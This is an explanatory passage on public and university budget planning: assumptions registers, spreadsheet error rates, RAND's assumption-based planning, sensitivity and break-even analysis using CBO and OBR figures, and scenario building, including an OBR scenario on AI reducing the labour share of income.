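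The Stanford work also helped to separate assumptions from decisions. A university can't choose the return on its endowment, but it can choose how much of the endowment to spend. *A Dynamic Equilibrium Model for University Budget Planning* treats the payout rate as a policy to set based on the budget and the total return, rather than as whatever the investments yield. The payout rate belongs in a model as an input, but someone who disputes it is disagreeing with a choice rather than a forecast.

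EDUCOM, a consortium of universities that promoted computing, turned Stanford's approach into a modelling language that others could use. It completed the EDUCOM Financial Planning Model (EFPM) in 1978, and the Lilly Foundation gave it $315,000 over the next two years to continue the work, according to EDUCAUSE's *Educom History*. *Financial Planning Models* (Wyatt, 1979) collects papers on how Harvard, Oberlin, Lehigh, Pennsylvania and the State University of New York at Albany applied the Stanford framework or built planning models of their own. Hopkins and Massy's book, *Planning Models for Colleges and Universities*, won the 1981 Lanchester Prize in operations research. The citation, in INFORMS's *David Hopkins*, describes such models as aids to decisions and as "vehicles for communicating problems and policies to the university community". A register of assumptions is also a way to communicate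 problems and policies.

Planning languages of this period could enforce the separation of inputs from formulas. IFPS, a commercial language that began at the University of Texas at Austin in the late 1970s, stored a model's rules apart from its data. Spreadsheets, which reached personal computers in 1979, put both in the same grid. A cell could contain a driver, a formula, or a formula with a driver typed into it, and all three looked like numbers on the screen. Anyone could now build a budget model in an afternoon without help from the computing department. That made "what if" questions easy to answer, but it also let every department keep its own enrolment figure. In 1991 the software company Lotus released Improv, a spreadsheet that kept formulas out of the cells, partly to reduce errors. It sold far fewer copies than the company's conventional spreadsheet, and Lotus dropped it within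 five years. Users evidently preferred the freedom of the conventional grid, so the people who build a model now have to keep its inputs and formulas separate themselves.

*What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 1998) reports that people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, in a few per cent of all spreadsheet cells. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9 per cent of cells. Seven audits of spreadsheets in use at organisations found errors in 24 per cent of 367 files, but the more recent ones, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86 per cent.

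These figures are less precise than they look. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying laboratory rates uncritically to working spreadsheets, because the conditions differ. The actuary Louise Pryor points out that the auditors may have chosen the files most likely to contain errors, and that studies define "significant error" differently. It is also often unclear whether a rate refers to all cells, all formulas or only unique formulas. A formula copied across 60 monthly columns fills 60 cells but gives only one chance to make a logical mistake.

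Even a low error rate is a problem in a large model, as Pryor's calculation shows. If 1 per cent of unique formulas are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* unique formulas contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 78 per cent for 150 formulas and 97 per cent for 350. For a model with ten formulas, about the size of the university's base case, it is just under 10 per cent.

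Many of those errors will be trivial, but a mistake worth 1 per cent of the university's income or costs could wipe out its surplus. Keeping each driver in one place should prevent one common error, an old value left in a forgotten formula. It won't prevent a total from leaving out a row, so someone other than the author has to check the formulas.

### Assumptions logs in government

The UK government's main guidance on such checks is the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), short for Analytical Quality Assurance. The first edition, in 2015, followed Sir Nicholas Macpherson's review of the government's models. The book's "assumptions log" is the same thing as an assumptions register. For each assumption, the log should include a description, estimates of its effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. A separate decisions log records choices.

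The main difference from a simple list of assumptions is the sign-off. The person who commissioned the analysis, or a governance group, has to accept the assumptions, ideally before the analysts finish the calculations. According to the guidance, formal agreement reduces rework and so leaves more time for checking. It also makes it harder for a minister or university president to reject an assumption only after seeing the results.

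The *AQuA Book* distinguishes verification, which establishes that a model meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it suits its purpose. A spreadsheet could correctly multiply 10,200 students by $12,000 and pass verification, but fail validation because the budget needed average enrollment over the year. The person who checks the work must be independent of the analyst, however simple the analysis. The requirement for the log's contents is weaker. A department "should" include them, which means it must either do so or explain why not.

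These procedures reduce errors but do not eliminate them. The Department for Education's quality assurance process did not detect a mistake in its school funding allocations for 2024-25. The department commissioned and published an outside review, and the *AQuA Book* presents the case as an example of openness.

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for government analysts, has a more detailed template. Besides an assumption's value and basis, the template has fields for a plausible range, the other assumptions it depends on, the exact place in the code or document where it applies, and the dates of the last and next reviews. Analysts rate the quality of the evidence red, amber or green, rate how sensitive the result is to the assumption, and then give the assumption an overall risk score. The guide recommends a single shared log, kept under version control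 if the model is written in code, so that there is only one current version.

The dependencies field is easy to neglect, but it helps with later scenario work. In the university's register, the state grant and student numbers are in separate rows, but a recession may change both. An analyst who has recorded the link is less likely to change one and forget the other.

The guide asks analysts to log all their assumptions, but any budget depends on hundreds of them, and staff are unlikely to maintain a register that long. The risk score helps staff decide how often to review each assumption. One that rests on weak evidence and has a large effect deserves a review every month, while one with strong evidence and little effect can wait a year.

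### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A register lists only the assumptions its compilers thought of. While helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead, RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding the others. The Army had been extrapolating from trends, which works poorly when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead starts from an existing plan and identifies what has to be true for it to work. The method's five steps can be applied to the university's budget.

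1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. The $60 million state grant qualifies, because the university could not keep its present staff without it.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period of the plan. A legislature could cut the grant next year, so the grant is vulnerable even in a one-year budget. The planners don't have to predict a cut, only to accept that one could happen.
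3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is weakening. For the grant, it could be state tax receipts more than 3 per cent below estimate for two quarters in a row. "Worsening state finances" would be too vague, since people could argue about whether it had happened.
4. **Choose shaping actions**, which try to influence whether the assumption holds. The university could lobby for a funding agreement that covers several years.
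5. **Choose hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure. Planners imagine a world in which the grant has already fallen and ask what they would wish they had done. They might decide to fill some posts on fixed-term contracts, so that the pay bill could fall quickly.

The last three steps depend on the first two but not on one another, so planners can take them in any order. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book of the same title as the earlier report, illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with an unreliable car. Before driving it to an important dinner, you can have it repaired, which is shaping, or arrange to borrow a neighbour's if it breaks down, which is hedging.

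The hardest assumptions to write down are the ones planners don't know they are making. Suppose the university's figure of $12,000 per student is the average for 8,000 in-state students who pay $10,000 and 2,000 out-of-state students who pay $20,000. The budget then assumes that this mix will continue, but the register lists only the average. If the share of out-of-state students fell, tuition income could fall short even if total enrolment matched the forecast.

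RAND researchers looked for assumptions in an Army planning document by identifying its choices and asking what view of the world would make each one sensible. They also interviewed the people who wrote it. They found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones arguably met their own test of importance. One was that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. If the same is true of budgets, a register that only copies the assumptions stated in planning documents will miss some of the ones that matter most. Dewar suggests showing the list to newcomers and telling them it contains only the assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add obvious ones the planners missed.

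The evidence that the method improves plans is mostly anecdotal, and it comes from the people who developed it. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. He seemed taken aback, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much about it. Dewar counts this as a partial success because the company was not entirely surprised, but he describes no way in which it was better prepared. The 1993 report concedes that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and proposes to judge it by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, since planners could enjoy an exercise that changed none of their decisions.

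Planners leave some assumptions off the list because writing them down would cause trouble. A university whose projected pay bill depends on closing a department may not want to record that where the department's staff can read it. Dewar and colleagues call these suppressed assumptions. They take no position on whether such assumptions should stay unwritten, but advise planners to review them periodically, in private if necessary, because an assumption that nobody mentions can fail as easily as any other.

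## Sensitivity analysis: changing one assumption at a time

An assumptions register lists what a budget depends on, and sensitivity analysis estimates how much each entry matters. For a small change in one assumption, the estimate reduces to a multiplication:

Change in balance ≈ sensitivity × change in assumption

Sensitivity is how much the balance changes when an assumption changes by one unit. The invented university has 10,000 students, net tuition of $12,000 each and a $2 million surplus. If enrolment is 1 per cent below forecast, it loses 100 students and $1.2 million. Each extra percentage point on its $130 million pay bill costs $1.3 million. With these two numbers, the finance director can answer questions in a meeting without rerunning the model. A 3 per cent fall in enrolment would cost about 3 × $1.2 million, or $3.6 million, and turn the surplus into a $1.6 million deficit.

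### Which assumptions matter most

The table applies the formula to every line of the university's budget. The plausible changes are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Assumption | Cost if 1% worse | Plausible adverse change | Cost of that change | Change that would erase the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State grant | $0.6m | 10% | $6.0m | 3.3% |
| Students | $1.2m | 3% | $3.6m | 1.7% |
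| Net tuition per student | $1.2m | 2% | $2.4m | 1.7% |
| Other costs | $0.7m | 3% | $2.0m | 2.9% |
| Other income | $0.2m | 10% | $2.0m | 10% |
| Pay | $1.3m | 1% | $1.3m | 1.5% |

If every assumption turned out 1 per cent worse, pay would hurt the budget most. But the finance office is unlikely to be equally wrong about everything. It knows who is on the payroll and has already agreed the pay rise, so it expects an error in pay of about 1 per cent at worst. The state grant is only a governor's proposal, and the legislature could cut it by 10 per cent. Once the analyst allows for this, the grant becomes the largest risk and pay the smallest. Analysts often show these costs in a bar chart with the longest bar at the top, called a tornado chart because of its shape.

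Ranking assumptions by plausible change is more useful than ranking them by equal change, but it's easier to get wrong because someone has to judge what is plausible. If an overconfident registrar put the enrolment risk at 1 per cent instead of 3, enrolment would drop from second place to last. Past errors are a better guide than the opinion of the person who made the forecast. If enrolment has fallen 3 per cent short of forecast in the past ten years, the table should include a 3 per cent fall.

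### Small errors that last ten years

The university's sensitivities apply to a single year. In a longer projection, errors in growth rates matter much more, because each year's growth builds on the level reached the year before. Suppose a government collects $1,000 billion and expects revenue to grow by 4 per cent a year, but it grows by 3.9 per cent. After one year, revenue is $1 billion short. In the tenth year the government collects $1,466 billion instead of $1,480 billion, a shortfall of $14 billion, and the total loss over the decade is about $70 billion. The government also has to pay interest on whatever it borrows to cover the loss.

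In its 2027 budget, the White House (2026) estimated what would happen if real GDP growth were one percentage point below its forecast. If growth fell short only in 2026 and the economy later recovered the lost output, deficits over 2026 to 2036 would be $129 billion larger. If the economy never recovered the lost output, they would be $1.3 trillion larger. If growth fell short every year, they would be $4.3 trillion larger, with the annual increase rising from $78 billion in 2027 to $834 billion in 2036. The $4.3 trillion estimate assumes no change in unemployment, while the two smaller estimates include higher unemployment, so the gap between them would be wider if all three used the same unemployment assumption.

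These estimates also show how much a budget can depend on its growth forecast. The White House expects growth to average 3.0 per cent a year from 2026 to 2036, whereas CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects 2.2 per cent in 2026 and 1.8 per cent annually after that. By the White House's own sensitivity estimates, growth at CBO's rates would add roughly $5 trillion to the deficits the White House projects. Part of the gap between the forecasts arises because the White House assumes that its proposals will take effect, while CBO assumes current law. But a one-point error would not be unusual, because White House forecasts of growth over the next two years have been too high by an average of one percentage point a year since 2002.

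### CBO's rules of thumb

CBO publishes its sensitivities as "rules of thumb". Each one moves an economic variable by 0.1 percentage point a year in the direction that increases the deficit. The four cases are slower productivity growth, slower labour force growth, higher interest rates, and higher inflation accompanied by higher interest rates. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026), each case adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to the baseline deficit of $24.4 trillion for 2027 to 2036.

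Interest rates probably have the largest effect. CBO offers a workbook that lets users change the variables themselves. CRFB's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* used it to estimate that a 0.1-point rise in all interest rates would increase deficits by $387 billion, close to the top of CBO's range.

CBO (2024) broke down each variable's effect on the budget into revenue, spending and interest. The table gives CBO's totals for 2025 to 2034, a period with a projected baseline deficit of $20.0 trillion. The amounts are out of date, but they show how each variable affects the budget.

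| Change of 0.1 point a year | Revenue | Spending on programmes | Interest | Ten-year deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower productivity growth | −$524bn | −$38bn | −$182bn | +$304bn |
| Slower labour force growth | −$184bn | +$25bn | −$67bn | +$142bn |
| Higher interest rates | +$2bn | none | +$326bn | +$324bn |
| Higher inflation and interest rates | +$370bn | +$302bn | +$332bn | +$263bn |

Slower productivity growth mainly reduces revenue. Workers and equipment produce less, which lowers wages and profits and the taxes collected on them. By 2034 GDP is 1.4 per cent lower. Eleven years of growing 0.1 points more slowly would account for only about 1.1 per cent, but lower wages also reduce the supply of labour and lower returns reduce investment. Lower returns bring down interest rates on government debt as well, which saves the Treasury $208 billion before counting interest on the extra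 borrowing. Because these savings come early, the deficit is about $1 billion smaller than in the baseline in the first two years, but by 2034 it is $71 billion larger.

Slower labour force growth costs about half as much. Fewer workers use the same capital, so each earns a little more, which makes up some of the lost tax. Higher wages also raise pension benefits and health care costs, so programme spending rises slightly.

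Higher interest rates affect the budget gradually, because the Treasury pays the new rate only when it replaces old debt or borrows more. The annual cost of the higher rates grows from $15 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2034. Of the ten-year total, $47 billion is interest on the additional borrowing, which is mostly needed to cover the higher interest.

Higher inflation raises tax receipts, but it raises spending on benefits and interest by more. The opposite was true in 1981, because inflation pushed taxpayers into higher tax brackets. Most US income tax thresholds now rise with prices, so receipts grow roughly in line with incomes.

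An office has to recalculate its sensitivities regularly. In its 2025 edition, CBO put the range at $184 billion to $388 billion, with a baseline deficit of $21.8 trillion. A year later the baseline deficit was larger but both ends of the range were lower, so scaling up the old figures would have given the wrong answer.

The 0.1-point change is only a convenient unit. In 2024 CBO expected growth of 2.1 per cent in 2027, with a two-thirds chance that it would be between zero and 4.1 per cent. An error of one point in a single year would be ordinary, but an error that size every year for a decade would be much less common.

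### Break-even points for the UK margin

Break-even analysis runs the formula backwards. Instead of asking how much a given change would cost, the analyst asks how large a change would bring the balance down to zero, or to some other limit that matters:

Break-even change = margin ÷ sensitivity

The university's $2 million surplus disappears if it enrols 167 (1.7 per cent) fewer students than forecast. The forecast already allows for 200 withdrawals, so the surplus depends on withdrawals staying below 367.

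In October 2026 the UK government's margin against its main target for 2029-30 was £14.5 billion. The OBR published four sensitivities for the same balance. The last column of the table divides the margin by each sensitivity, assuming the effects are linear. Gilts are UK government bonds, and the effective tax rate is roughly the share of income collected in tax.

| Change | Cost in 2029-30 | Cost in 2031-32 | Change that would erase the margin |
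|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth 0.1 point lower a year from 2027-28 | £5bn | £9bn | About 0.3 points a year |
| Effective tax rate 1 point lower from 2027-28 | £35bn | £38bn | 0.4 points |
| Gilt yields and Bank Rate 1 point higher | £13bn | £16bn | 1.1 points |
| Inflation 1 point higher each year | £9bn | £11bn | 1.6 points |

Growth is the assumption with the least room for error. It looks like the smallest risk in the table only because its figure shows the effect of a change of a tenth of a point, while the others show the effect of a full point. If nominal GDP grew 0.3 points a year more slowly from 2027-28, it would be about 0.9 per cent lower by 2029-30, and the margin would be gone. Between March and October 2026 the OBR cut its forecast of real growth in 2027 by about half a point, which is more than 0.3 points in a single year. The margin survived partly because the OBR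 expects the economy to make up the loss by 2030.

A 1.1-point rise in gilt yields would be a larger shock by recent standards. From March to October 2026 the ten-year yield moved between about 4.5 and 5.5 per cent, so yields would have to rise by slightly more than the width of that range and stay there. But two smaller changes could together eliminate the margin. If growth were 0.15 points a year lower and yields 0.55 points higher, the combined effect would be about £14.7 billion, assuming the two did not interact. Changes of this size are common. Before counting new policies, revisions to the forecast raised the margin by £8 billion between November 2025 and March 2026, then cut it by £11 billion by October.

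Sometimes the analyst finds that no plausible change would reach the break-even point. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* concludes that only quite favourable changes in the baseline's assumptions would put US fiscal policy on a sustainable course without major policy changes. Whether growth is 1.8 or 1.9 per cent is then unlikely to affect the conclusion, although it still affects the size of the deficit.

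### Where the formula stops working

Economic variables rarely move alone. For example, the White House estimated that if inflation were one point higher every year and interest rates stayed the same, deficits over 2026 to 2036 would fall by $1.0 trillion. If interest rates also rose by a point, deficits would increase by $2.7 trillion. The second estimate is more realistic over a decade, because lenders who expect higher inflation usually demand higher interest rates.

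The OBR's inflation figure has a similar limitation because it covers only the interest on index-linked gilts, bonds whose payments rise with prices. Higher inflation would also push up wages and therefore tax receipts, especially while the government keeps income tax thresholds frozen, and it would put pressure on departments whose budgets are fixed in cash. The £9 billion is a good estimate of one effect, but the total effect on the balance could be larger, smaller or favourable.

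Adding separate sensitivities together can also give the wrong total. CBO warns that if productivity and the labour force both grew more slowly, the two effects could interact, making the total reduction in output larger or smaller than their sum.

The formula is also linear, so it fails where the budget has a threshold. Suppose the state deducts $5 million from the university's grant if enrolment falls below 9,600. A 3 per cent fall costs $3.6 million, in line with the formula, but a 5 per cent fall costs $11 million instead of $6 million. An analyst who tested only a 1 per cent change would miss the threshold. A similar problem arose in CBO's 2024 estimates, because a law capped most discretionary funding until 2025. Higher inflation could not affect the capped amounts, but it raised projected spending after the caps expired.

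Large changes make sensitivity estimates less reliable even when there is no obvious threshold. CBO compared its rules of thumb with its fuller models and found that the rules were reasonable approximations only for changes, in either direction, of up to half a point a year in productivity growth, three-quarters of a point in labour force growth and one point in interest rates or inflation. CRFB's estimate that interest rates one point higher would add $3.5 trillion to the debt is at the edge of that range. The estimate is about nine times the effect of a 0.1-point rise, so the tool behind it is close to linear, but this is weak evidence about how investors would behave if US borrowing costs rose that far.

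Raising and lowering an assumption by the same amount may change the forecast by different amounts. In November 2025 the OBR estimated that borrowing in 2030-31 would be about £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, and about £40 billion higher if it were half a percentage point lower.

The effect on the deficit also depends on when growth changes. If labour force growth were half a point lower in 2034 but matched CBO's forecast in every other year, the average shortfall would be almost 0.05 points a year, half the size of CBO's standard change. The effect on the ten-year deficit would be much less than half as large, because a loss in the final year has no time to compound.

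The formula also leaves out how governments respond. The White House notes that its estimates do not anticipate the tax cuts or spending increases that policymakers might well adopt in a recession. CBO's rules also exclude the cause of an economic change. If Congress passed a large spending bill that raised inflation, the inflation rule would cover the cost of higher prices but not the cost of the bill. A sensitivity is therefore most useful to someone deciding how to respond. If enrolment falls by 3 per cent, the university's president knows that the budget needs about $3.6 million from savings, reserves or other income. If the president then freezes recruitment, the recorded balance will be better than the formula predicted, even if the formula correctly estimated the effect of lower enrolment.

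## Building scenarios in which several assumptions change together

A sensitivity estimate shows how much a forecast would change if one assumption were wrong and the others held. Real events usually change several assumptions at once, so an analyst building a scenario starts with an event and works out which assumptions it would affect. The analyst chooses the uncertain drivers that matter, decides which would move together, sets the size of each change, and decides whether to include anyone's response to the event. The analyst then runs the model that produced the baseline and reports the difference.

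### A downturn at the invented university

The invented university has a $2 million surplus. Its scenario can begin with the state grant, student numbers and net tuition per student, because the sensitivity table shows that plausible changes in these would cost the most. Pay is the largest line in the budget, but the scenario can keep the existing pay forecast because the finance office can predict pay closely.

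To decide which drivers move together, the analyst needs a cause, such as a regional recession. State tax receipts fall, and the legislature cuts the university's grant. Families have less money, so the university gives more financial aid, which lowers net tuition per student. Some students can no longer afford to enroll. The assumption that enrollment falls is the weakest link, because some people return to study when jobs are scarce, and the analyst should expect the registrar to challenge it.

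*The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), a review of scenario methods in climate, energy and law, illustrates the same step with a local authority considering a district heating scheme. A party with a green agenda might win the next election, and it would probably raise both taxes on emissions and subsidies for renewable energy. A scenario that raised the taxes but not the subsidies would therefore be unlikely. Wheatcroft and colleagues argue that such links are easier to handle in scenarios than in sensitivity analysis, because the analyst has to work them out for only a few cases.

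The sizes of the changes should also fit together. Suppose that in the university's worst recent downturn enrolment fell by 10 per cent, net tuition per student by 3 per cent and the grant by 5 per cent. If the 10 per cent cut to the grant in the sensitivity table came from a different year and had a different cause, using it here would mix two bad years in one scenario.

In the first run, the university does nothing in response and keeps all its staff, so costs stay at $198 million.

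| | Baseline | Downturn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| Net tuition per student | $12,000 | $11,640 | −$360 |
| Net tuition | $120.00m | $104.76m | −$15.24m |
| State grant | $60.00m | $57.00m | −$3.00m |
| Other income | $20.00m | $20.00m | none |
| Costs | $198.00m | $198.00m | none |
| **Balance** | **+$2.00m** | **−$16.24m** | **−$18.24m** |

Adding the separate sensitivities, $12 million for enrolment and $3.6 million for price, gives a tuition loss of $15.6 million. The loss when both change together is $15.24 million, because the $360 price reduction doesn't apply to the 1,000 students who have left.

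That interaction is small and works in the university's favour, but others may be larger or work against it. If the state deducted $5 million from the grant when enrolment fell below 9,600, as in an earlier example, the deficit would be $21.24 million. Running the scenario through the full model would include this deduction if someone had built the rule into it. The line for other income shows no change, but if half of that income came from students, through catering and rents for example, the downturn would cost another $1 million. A model with $20 million typed into that cell would leave out this loss.

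The model also doesn't show whether two of the assumptions describe the same change. The $12,000 average comes from 8,000 in-state students paying $10,000 and 2,000 out-of-state students paying $20,000. If the university lost 476 of the first group and 524 of the second, it would have 9,000 students paying an average of $11,640, with no change in what any of them pays. In that case the students who left caused the fall in average price, and extra financial aid would reduce income further.

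A second run can include the university's response. If the university left 3 per cent of its pay budget unspent by not replacing people who leave, it would save $3.9 million and cut the deficit to $12.34 million. Showing both runs lets trustees see how much of the result comes from the recession and how much from a decision the board has yet to make.

### The OBR's energy scenarios

The OBR followed much the same steps on a larger scale in October 2026, when it published two scenarios for energy prices. Energy prices were an easy choice of uncertain driver because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up oil and gas prices, which were still volatile.

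The OBR based the size of the change on the prices of options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Options cost more when traders think prices could move a long way, so their cost implies a range of possible outcomes. The OBR set its near-term price paths one standard deviation above and below the central path. In a normal distribution, about one outcome in six lies beyond that point on each side, so the "severe shock" is less extreme than its name suggests, at least at the start. The OBR also used its own judgement to make the shock last longer than markets expected.

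| | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | Falls from a peak of $95 a barrel in mid-2026 to just above $70 by late 2028 | Peaks at about 150 pence a therm in late 2026, then falls to about 70 by mid-2028 |
| Severe shock | Peaks at about $115 in early 2027, stays at $100 or more throughout the year, and remains high until 2031 | Peaks at 275 pence and stays above 150 throughout 2027 |
| Orderly recovery | Falls to about $55 in spring 2027, then returns to the March 2026 forecast path in 2029 | Falls to about 55 pence in summer 2027, then returns to the March path in 2029 |

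The OBR then added the consequences of the severe shock in four layers, so that readers could see the effect of each.

In the scenario with the energy shock alone, inflation peaks at about 6 per cent in 2027, 2¼ percentage points above the central forecast, and economic growth that year is ¾ of a point lower. Interest rates do not respond, which is unrealistic but separates the cost of higher energy prices from the cost of the Bank of England's reaction. Borrowing is £7 billion higher in 2027-28, mainly because the government pays more on index-linked bonds, and £4 billion higher in 2031-32, mainly because welfare payments have risen with prices.

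**Tighter financial conditions.** Bank Rate rises by about one percentage point more than in the central forecast by late 2027, and government bond yields stay about one point higher. The OBR took the path of Bank Rate from a formula published by the Bank that links the rate to current inflation, though it acknowledged that the Bank's committee does not set rates by formula. Higher debt interest adds an average of £11 billion a year to borrowing. If the increase in 2029-30 matched that average, this layer alone would use about three-quarters of the government's margin of about £15 billion against its main target.

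**Second-round effects on wages.** Workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices, so earnings grow by an extra half a percentage point a year from 2027 to 2029. This layer *reduces* borrowing, by an amount that grows to £13 billion in 2031-32, because higher pay brings in more income tax, particularly while tax thresholds are frozen.

Departmental budgets are fixed in cash, so inflation reduces what departments can buy. Keeping the budgets at the same real value as in the central forecast would cost £13 billion. The OBR reports this sum separately and leaves it out of the borrowing total, because the government would have to choose to spend it.

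The first three layers together raise borrowing by about £6 billion in 2031-32. By implication, tighter financial conditions add about £15 billion in that year, more than their average effect over the forecast.

| Borrowing in 2031-32 compared with the central forecast | Effect of the layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shock alone | +£4bn | +£4bn |
| Tighter financial conditions | about +£15bn | about +£19bn |
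| Second-round effects on wages | −£13bn | about +£6bn |
| Restoring departmental budgets, if the government chose to | +£13bn | about +£19bn |

The £6 billion total is small because it assumes that workers obtain higher pay and that ministers let inflation cut public services. On its own, it could mislead readers about how much a severe energy shock would affect the public finances. Borrowing would be about £19 billion higher, rather than £6 billion, if wages did not respond, or if they did and ministers protected departments from inflation. The two £13 billion differences are similar partly because the same inflation produces both. Without the wage effects, the general rise in prices would be about three-quarters smaller, so protecting departments would cost only about £3 billion.

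The OBR says that both the existence and the size of the wage effect are highly uncertain. Its central forecast assumes weaker wage effects than after the 2022 energy shock, because more people are now looking for work. Because the scenario is built in layers, a sceptical reader can remove the wage effect and still use the rest.

The orderly recovery scenario changes only two assumptions, energy prices and interest rates. Cheaper energy lowers inflation in 2027 to 2¼ per cent, 1¼ points below the central forecast, but leaves borrowing about the same by 2031-32. Lower interest rates then reduce borrowing by an average of £5 billion a year. The OBR left out wage effects because it expected them to be modest. The two scenarios are therefore not symmetrical, and the central forecast is not halfway between them.

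### Fifty-year scenarios

The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) extends the UK projections to 2075-76. In its baseline, debt rises from about 95 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300 per cent, mostly because an ageing population needs more health care and pensions. The OBR says that debt could not rise that far, since a government would have to raise taxes or cut spending first. The scenarios show how large that action would need to be. The last column of the table gives the permanent improvement in the balance before interest, starting in 2031-32, that would leave debt at 95 per cent of GDP in 2075-76.

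| Scenario | Change from the baseline | Debt in 2075-76, % of GDP | Improvement needed, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 300 | 3.8 |
| Higher starting deficit | The government fails to improve the balance before interest by 2030-31 | about 490 | 7.3 |
| Higher starting deficit and shocks | As above, with a major economic shock every nine years | 540 | 8.2 |
| Higher productivity | Efficiency grows by 1.3% a year instead of 1.0% | 180 | 1.8 |
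| Lower productivity | Efficiency grows by 0.2% a year | Rises almost 2½ times as fast | 8.6 |
| Higher population | More births and fewer deaths | 340 | 4.8 |
| Tax thresholds linked to prices | Thresholds no longer rise with earnings | 150 | 1.1 |

The second and third rows are layers, like those in the energy scenarios, but each adds a separate piece of bad luck or bad policy rather than following one event through the economy. A further layer lets interest rates respond to the growing debt, which takes the average rate the government pays to 9.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent in the baseline. The OBR adds the layers in a fixed order, so the report does not show how regular shocks would affect a government that had first reduced its deficit as planned. That is arguably what a Chancellor deciding whether to stick to the plan would most want to know.

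The OBR based the size of the productivity changes on past periods. The higher rate matches the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the lower rate matches the years since 2009. Here "efficiency" means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The OBR also let investment respond, since companies invest more when new equipment yields more. As a result, output per hour grows 0.4 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline in the higher scenario and 1.2 points slower in the lower one. The OBR held interest rates fixed in both scenarios, which keeps the comparison simple but is less plausible over fifty years.

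Assumptions about the government's response matter more than the extra growth. In the higher productivity scenario, the government keeps much of public spending at the same real level as in the baseline, so spending shrinks as a share of a larger economy and debt reaches only 180 per cent of GDP. In another version the OBR ran, spending keeps its baseline share of GDP and debt ends only a little below the baseline's 300 per cent. British governments have mostly kept spending between about 35 and 45 per cent of GDP since the war, however fast the economy grew, so the second version seems the better guide. The OBR describes the first as probably an upper bound on the benefit.

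The OBR's higher population scenario shows why it is worth running the model even when the answer seems obvious. Nine million more people might be expected to help pay for an ageing society, but debt is higher than in the baseline by about 40 per cent of GDP. GDP is about 6 per cent higher, and GDP per person is about 6 per cent lower. The OBR raised births and reduced deaths while keeping migration unchanged, which adds some workers but so many children and old people that the working-age share of the population falls. A scenario with more working-age migrants would have a similar name but could give the opposite result.

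The last row is a policy choice. Linking tax thresholds to prices would halve the final debt, but about two-thirds of the income distribution would end up paying income tax at 40 per cent or more. The OBR estimates that this could reduce labour supply by the equivalent of about two million people working average hours, a loss that the debt figure does not include.

### Artificial intelligence and the labour share

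The OBR's baseline assumes that artificial intelligence (AI) will raise productivity growth modestly, and a larger effect is one reason for its higher productivity scenario. A separate scenario asks what would happen to taxes if AI replaced workers, so that more of the country's income went to company owners and less to employees. Wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP to 20 per cent by 2075-76, and profits rise to fill the gap. The OBR taxes wages at an average of 46 per cent and profits at 27 per cent, so the loss of revenue is easy to check:

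20 per cent of GDP × (46% − 27%) = 3.8 per cent of GDP

A fall this large is at the upper end of what economists have modelled. The share of UK income going to labour has been roughly stable since the mid-1980s, a period that included the spread of computers. The scenario also assumes that the tax system does not change and that the extra profits are taxable in the UK.

The main weakness of the OBR's AI scenario is that GDP stays the same as in the baseline. An AI that could do half the paid work in the country would presumably raise output too, so higher productivity and a lower labour share belong in one scenario. The OBR mentions the link but does not calculate the combined effect. In a rough calculation from its figures, higher productivity reduces spending before interest by about 5 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, and the lower labour share reduces taxes by nearly 4 per cent. Together they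 would improve the annual balance by only about 1 per cent of GDP, even with the generous assumption about spending restraint. If spending kept pace with GDP, the balance before interest would be worse than in the baseline.

### How many scenarios, and what to call them

If each of the university's six assumptions could be high, central or low, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations. A spreadsheet can calculate all of them, but that is far too many for a board to read. Wheatcroft and colleagues report that guidance often recommends a maximum of three to five scenarios, to avoid confusion. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating narrative scenario planning, describes the usual method, in which a workshop picks the two most uncertain drivers and combines the extremes of each to produce four scenarios. The paper argues that a workshop with three to five scenarios leaves some futures unexplored.

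The objection is fair, but adding more scenarios isn't always the solution. For the university, combining each enrolment level with each grant level, using the sizes of the changes in the downturn scenario, would give balances of +$2 million, −$1 million, −$10 million and −$13 million. The second case is so close to the first that it adds little, and all four leave out the fall in net tuition. The single downturn scenario, which has a cause and changes three drivers, is more useful than all four. The OBR's long-term report has more than five scenarios, but it groups them by whether they vary the path of debt, the economy or government policy, so readers compare only a few at a time.

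Wheatcroft and colleagues relay five tests, originally written for climate risk, that a set of scenarios should meet. Each scenario should be plausible, distinct from the others, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what people already expect. The four scenarios in the *2025-2028 estimated multi-year consolidated operating budget* of Ontario Tech, a Canadian university, pass some of these tests and fail another. Each scenario builds on the one before.

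1. "Business as usual" has domestic enrolment growing with the population, domestic tuition frozen until 2027 and then rising by 2 per cent, and modest growth in international students after two years.
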